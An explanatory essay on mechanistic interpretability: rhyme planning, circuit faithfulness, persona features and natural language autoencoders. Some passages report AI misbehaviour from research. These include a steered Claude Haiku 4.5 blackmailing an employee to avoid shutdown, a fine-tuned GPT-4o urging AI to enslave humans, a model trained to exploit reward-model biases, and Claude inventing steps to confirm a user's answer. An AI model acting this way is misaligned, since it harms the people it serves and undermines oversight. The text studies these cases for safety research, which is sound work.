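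*SAEBench* (2025) compared autoencoders for the trained Pythia-1B with autoencoders for a version of the model with random weights. The trained model's features did significantly better on most tests that use known categories, such as finding a few features that identify a given concept. The random model's features scored higher on one test, which measures whether removing features makes the intended classifier less accurate. According to the paper, this comparison may be misleading because classifiers on the random model were much less accurate to begin with.

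Interventions give better evidence that an explanation describes something the model learned in training. The swap that changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento depends on knowledge that an untrained model doesn't have. A feature that is easy to label is weak evidence until someone has run the same procedure on random weights for comparison.

### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about a circuit or feature only if the researchers report the details that determine its score. This checklist uses the Mary and John circuit as an example.

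| Item | Mary and John circuit |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small |
| Prompts | 15 sentence templates in both name orders, with one-token names |
| Measure | Logit of the right name minus logit of the wrong one, averaged before dividing |
| Baseline | Each head's average over sentences of the same template with three unrelated names |
| What the test changes | Outputs of heads outside the circuit, at specific positions |
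| Share recovered | 87% |
| Spread between prompts | Interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points, measured later by Miller and colleagues |
| Worst case found | Circuit and model differ by 3.09 after the same heads are removed |
| Comparison | A smaller circuit, which is about as faithful but less complete |
| Prediction on new prompts | More errors when both names occur twice, confirmed |
| Left out | The role of the MLPs and normalisation, and why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do |

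## What the account leaves unexplained about behaviour

If researchers filled every gap in their explanation of "Mary", including the MLPs and the normalisation, they would know exactly why GPT-2 small prefers that name to "John" at the end of one sentence. But people who rely on a language model usually want to know other things, such as whether it is honest or what it will do once it can send emails and run programs.

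### A word chosen before its line

Because a model writes an answer one token at a time, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

An explanation of one prediction covers only one token, but some tokens make sense only in light of later ones. Rhyme is a clear example. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

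The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, before the model had written any of that line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for "like", where they promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". Grammar therefore explains only part of why the model wrote "like".

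In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder lacked the right features or the model doesn't always plan.

### Do other models plan?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, objected that this evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler tool. For two groups of rhymes, they averaged the residual vector at the end of the first line and took the difference:

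steering vector = 1.5 × (average for rhyme 2 − average for rhyme 1)

If lines ending in "-ick" average (1, 0) and lines ending in "-ain" average (0, 2), a steering vector of 1.5 times the difference is (−1.5, 3). Adding it to a line ending in "brick" at (1, 0) gives (−0.5, 3), which is beyond the "-ain" average. Gemma 2 9B continued one such line, about a brick house, with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, the favoured ending became "sun and rain".

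Steering the models at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as most of them rhymed without steering. This alone is weak evidence of planning, because a model that looks back at "brick" only when it needs a rhyme would respond the same way. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model complete the second line again. The original rhyme came back more often than chance in every model, so the remaining words already made it more likely. They conclude that such planning is universal, starting at 1 billion parameters.

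Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They define a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the text leading up to it. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but that isn't planning if the representation has no effect on the next word, "is".

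Researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. But when the researchers kept steering towards the new rhyme, the models reached it as often from the original second line as from the one written under steering, so steering had not produced a line that better set up the new rhyme.

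The two tests depend to different degrees on how well a line's earlier words prepare for its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's steering still pushes the model towards the new rhyme at the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the words before it. In the test by Maar and colleagues, only those earlier words remain to guide the model towards the rhyme. The most likely explanation is that a line's earlier words favour its rhyme in most models, but only slightly in Qwen3.

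Models also differ in which position they take the rhyme from. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used a linear probe to read the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. They then replaced the vector there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines used the other rhyme, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In every other model the replacement had almost no effect, because the model still used the last word of the first line and not the information the probe had found at the line break.

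Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text. Using the current vector, the probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from token frequencies. Models may therefore plan this way only when a task requires it, and may predict most tokens without it.

### Long answers and agents

An answer of 500 tokens has 500 attribution graphs, one for each token, and each graph treats the preceding text as given. If a model recommends an operation to a patient, the reason may not appear in any single graph, because the recommendation emerges over several sentences that the model could have worded differently. When no single token is revealing, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction that represents a general action, such as refusing. A researcher would first have to find such a direction and show that it causes the action.

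Small errors also accumulate. If a simplified substitute for a model picks the same token as the original 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will reproduce a 100-token answer exactly in 37% of cases and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000. Most purposes don't require exact reproduction, because many wordings can give the same advice. Still, a good score on single tokens is weak evidence that the substitute will match the model over a long text.

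When a model runs as an agent, some of its input comes from outside the model, such as the error message returned by a command it has run. The weights determine how the model responds to the message, but the message itself depends on the computer that ran the command. An early random draw can also send two runs of the same agent to different websites, after which they have little text in common. Explaining such a run requires an account of the environment as well as the model, and running the agent many times will often be an easier way to learn what it tends to do.

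Explanations of single tokens remain useful for long outputs because the text can misrepresent how the model produced it. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which a user suggested an answer to a difficult problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the suggestion and invented an intermediate value that would lead to it. The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer.

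### From one prompt to conduct in general

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Predicting how the model will behave requires a claim about every situation it might encounter.

Even translations of the same question can have partly different explanations. The researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and grouped 27 features that seemed to work independently of language. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

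The same model can plan in one task and hardly at all in another. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3-14B writes "an" because features for "accountant" are already active. Setting such features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an" but had almost no effect on examples where the right word was "a", the more common article. But Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning when this model wrote couplets. They expect models to acquire planning piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in training and where planning most reduces the loss.

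A feature's label doesn't reliably predict its effect on behaviour either. Anthropic tested several features related to desperation on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where an assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an employee. Haiku generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail the employee, while strengthening the others had no effect, although the features' usual descriptions were similar. The researchers think most of the features concern talking about desperation and one concerns acting on it, judging by the later features they connect to. A monitor chosen by label could therefore easily track the wrong feature. The experiment also doesn't show that the model would act this way without artificial strengthening.

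Some mechanistic explanations can be used to predict behaviour on new inputs. Researchers used the circuit for nested lists in a weight-sparse model to predict that long lists would cause errors, and the model did make errors on them. This worked because the explanation stated a rule about the input, and the researchers could write lists to test it. But nobody can write out all the situations in which a model might deceive a user. Heads that follow a simple rule on artificial sentences may depart from it on ordinary text, and several circuits can pass the same tests, so success on the tested prompts does not show that an explanation holds for others.

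This limits what we can conclude when a safety audit finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an audit would detect the problem in a quarter of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower the chance only to 7.7%. If the audit caught 95% of dangerous models, a clean result would lower it to about 0.6%. These figures are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues say of their own method that a failure to find problems would justify only a very modest change of opinion.

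### Why training produced these weights

A model's weights are the result of training, but they contain no record of which examples shaped them or why. The effects of those examples can be surprising. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

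Insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the broad change in the model's behaviour. The change didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give insecure code. An attribution graph of one hostile answer could show which features promoted it, but not why training on insecure code had strengthened those features.

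Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers supplied part of the missing explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning, and found several features that represent misaligned personas. The most influential was a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

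This gives a plausible account of how the training data changed the model's behaviour. The model had learned to represent malicious characters from its original training text, training on insecure code made that representation more active, and the representation affects answers on every topic. The persona feature can also serve as a warning sign during training. But the model could have fitted the same examples by learning only to write insecure code, and finding the feature doesn't by itself explain why training strengthened the persona instead.

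### Traits without an agreed translation

Researchers know what to look for when they search a model for the step from Dallas to Texas, but they have no such description of honesty or of a goal. Lindsey and colleagues came close to describing a goal when they studied a model that other researchers had given a hidden one. Training had taught this model to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favours recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

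Features for these biases were active in every dialogue between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. In one dialogue, the model abruptly changed the subject to calling the emergency services or to voting. Suppressing the bias features reduced the share of answers that did this to 6% and 0%.

When a user asked for the best ingredient for soup and the model answered "Chocolate", most of the influence came from features for ordinary recipes. Training had apparently also built the habit into how the model handles cooking. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both routes affected the answer. One could call the bias features the model's goal and the recipe route a habit, or count both as the goal. The graph doesn't show which description is right, and a developer who wanted to remove the goal would need to know.

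Honesty is even harder to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly described how it had added 36 and 59, and it invented a paper by a researcher whose name it recognised. To lie, the model would have to represent the truth and state something else, and it is not clear that it did so in either case.

Detecting lies therefore requires a way to tell what a model takes to be true, and models can represent one fact in several ways. After one edit in the workspace experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called a Spanish passage French but continued it in Spanish. Which language the model believed the passage was in depends partly on what "belief" means. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers as continuing partners to clarify such concepts. More detailed circuits won't supply a definition, but they can reveal distinctions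 that a good definition has to account for.

### "It only predicts the next token"

A language model outputs a prediction of the next token, and the first stage of its training rewards accurate predictions, though later stages often reward whole answers. These facts don't determine how the model computes its predictions, so they don't rule out planning, reasoning or pursuing goals, although people sometimes infer that they do.

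Good prediction can require planning. People who write couplets choose the middle of a line with its ending in mind, so a model that anticipates the ending can predict the middle better. The features at the line break in the Haiku model show that a next-token predictor can prepare for a later word.

A better argument that such training discourages planning is that the model is always given the real text up to the current token. If it fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" correctly. Hanna and Ameisen cite this as a possible reason why planning appears late. Some of the smaller Qwen3 models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Larger models trained in the same general way produced the right verb, so scale can reduce this weakness, and next-token prediction does not make it inevitable.

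A more serious objection, which Maar and colleagues quote from Kambhampati and others (2024), is that a system that takes constant time for each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. A single run has a fixed number of layers, so there must be problems that the model can't solve in one run. But a model that writes out its steps gets another run for each token, and each token it writes becomes an input to the next run. GPT-2 small can therefore perform at most 12 layers of computation in sequence for one token and up to 1,200 over 100 tokens. The argument shows that there are limits to what a model can do without written steps, but how much it can do with them has to be found by testing.

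The fact that a model plans a rhyme doesn't mean it has long-term aims or can scheme. Because of concerns about scheming, Hanna and Ameisen looked for complex planning in Qwen3 and found little.

### Can research close the gap?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for detailed reverse engineering in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that nobody can stop the progress of AI, but that people can still influence how it happens. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that he hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

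The strongest argument for this approach is that researchers can't test for a mechanism they haven't thought of. Lindsey and colleagues found the plan in the couplet because the graph included features they hadn't been looking for. They expect mechanisms to become harder to guess as models grow more capable. They say a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and see the overall picture in an hour or two, though validation takes longer. But they estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. They call the method a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term tool.

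Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. Its 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift to work that starts from a concrete problem. Researchers choose a proxy task that represents a safety goal and that they can measure on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complex ones only if these fail.

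Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. The interviewer Wiblin summarises Nanda as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda's approach is attractive because a team can find out whether a method helps without first agreeing on what it means to understand a model.

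A critical blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, replies that this standard will gradually displace understanding. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and the pragmatic approach compares them with methods that need fewer and don't use the model's internals. Work then survives if it wins the comparison, whether or not it explains anything. This is a real risk for research that needs many years to produce results, but less of a concern for a developer who has to decide this month whether to release a model.

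Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the bottom-up programme altogether. They say that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. They would work from the top down, starting with representations of whole concepts and their effects on behaviour. Other sciences offer good precedents. For example, an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. The steering vectors for rhymes are an example of the top-down approach. They require only two sets of examples, and they changed the output of models whose circuits nobody had mapped.

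The claim that reverse engineering has provided no insight is too strong, because detailed methods found Haiku's plan at the line break, which is an insight into behaviour. Top-down methods need a concept to start from, and a direction that controls the output may not be one the model normally uses. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite DeepMind's change of priorities in support of their view. But AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), one version of their article, says that DeepMind researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders, which is a narrower decision than giving up on studying mechanisms.

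In practice the approaches depend on each other. Anthropic's researchers first found rhyme planning in one model, using compute-intensive transcoders. Maar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google DeepMind, then looked for it in 23 other models using plain averages, but they knew where to look because of the earlier study. The work on persona features also combined approaches. OpenAI's researchers found the features with a bottom-up tool while investigating a specific failure, and the resulting explanation concerns a whole character.

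### Putting internal states into words

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes a residual vector in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, reads a vector h and writes a text about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the vector:

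loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(text)‖²

The idea is that a text from which one can rebuild the vector must contain much of the vector's information. The researchers report the share of variance that survives:

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average squared distance of h from the mean vector)

If always guessing the mean vector gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the reconstruction removes 70% of the error. The actual tools removed 60–80%.

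This loss doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first train both models on summaries of the text that produced each vector. During the later reinforcement learning, they penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The descriptions stay readable but often contain false details. If a passage mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the verbalizer may name a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

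The researchers checked the descriptions by editing them. In one case, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's vector at the line break after "grab it" mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned both versions of the description back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's own vector. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but it shows that the description had captured something that influences the later word.

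Another check involved early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. These examples confirmed the hypothesis independently of the tool.

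Such confirmation isn't available when the descriptions say that the model suspects a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, reports a rate of 26% for these descriptions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and under 1% in real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate. They conclude that the tool can detect unspoken awareness of being tested.

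The pattern supports them, but it has another possible explanation. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could recognise a typical test from what the vector contains even if the original model never did. It would be stronger evidence if changing the relevant part of a description changed the model's behaviour, as with the mouse. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, which claims more than these checks can establish.

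*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that natural language autoencoders fail as explanations, because nobody can trace which part of a vector led to which sentence, and as monitors, because the verbalizer's output can describe thoughts that aren't there. The objection to them as explanations is correct, since they describe a state but not the computation that produced it. The objection to them as monitors is too sweeping. When researchers gave automated auditors a deliberately misaligned model to investigate, those with the tool found the root cause more effectively than those without it, and could do so without seeing the training data. The tool can therefore provide useful leads despite being unreliable, provided that someone checks them.
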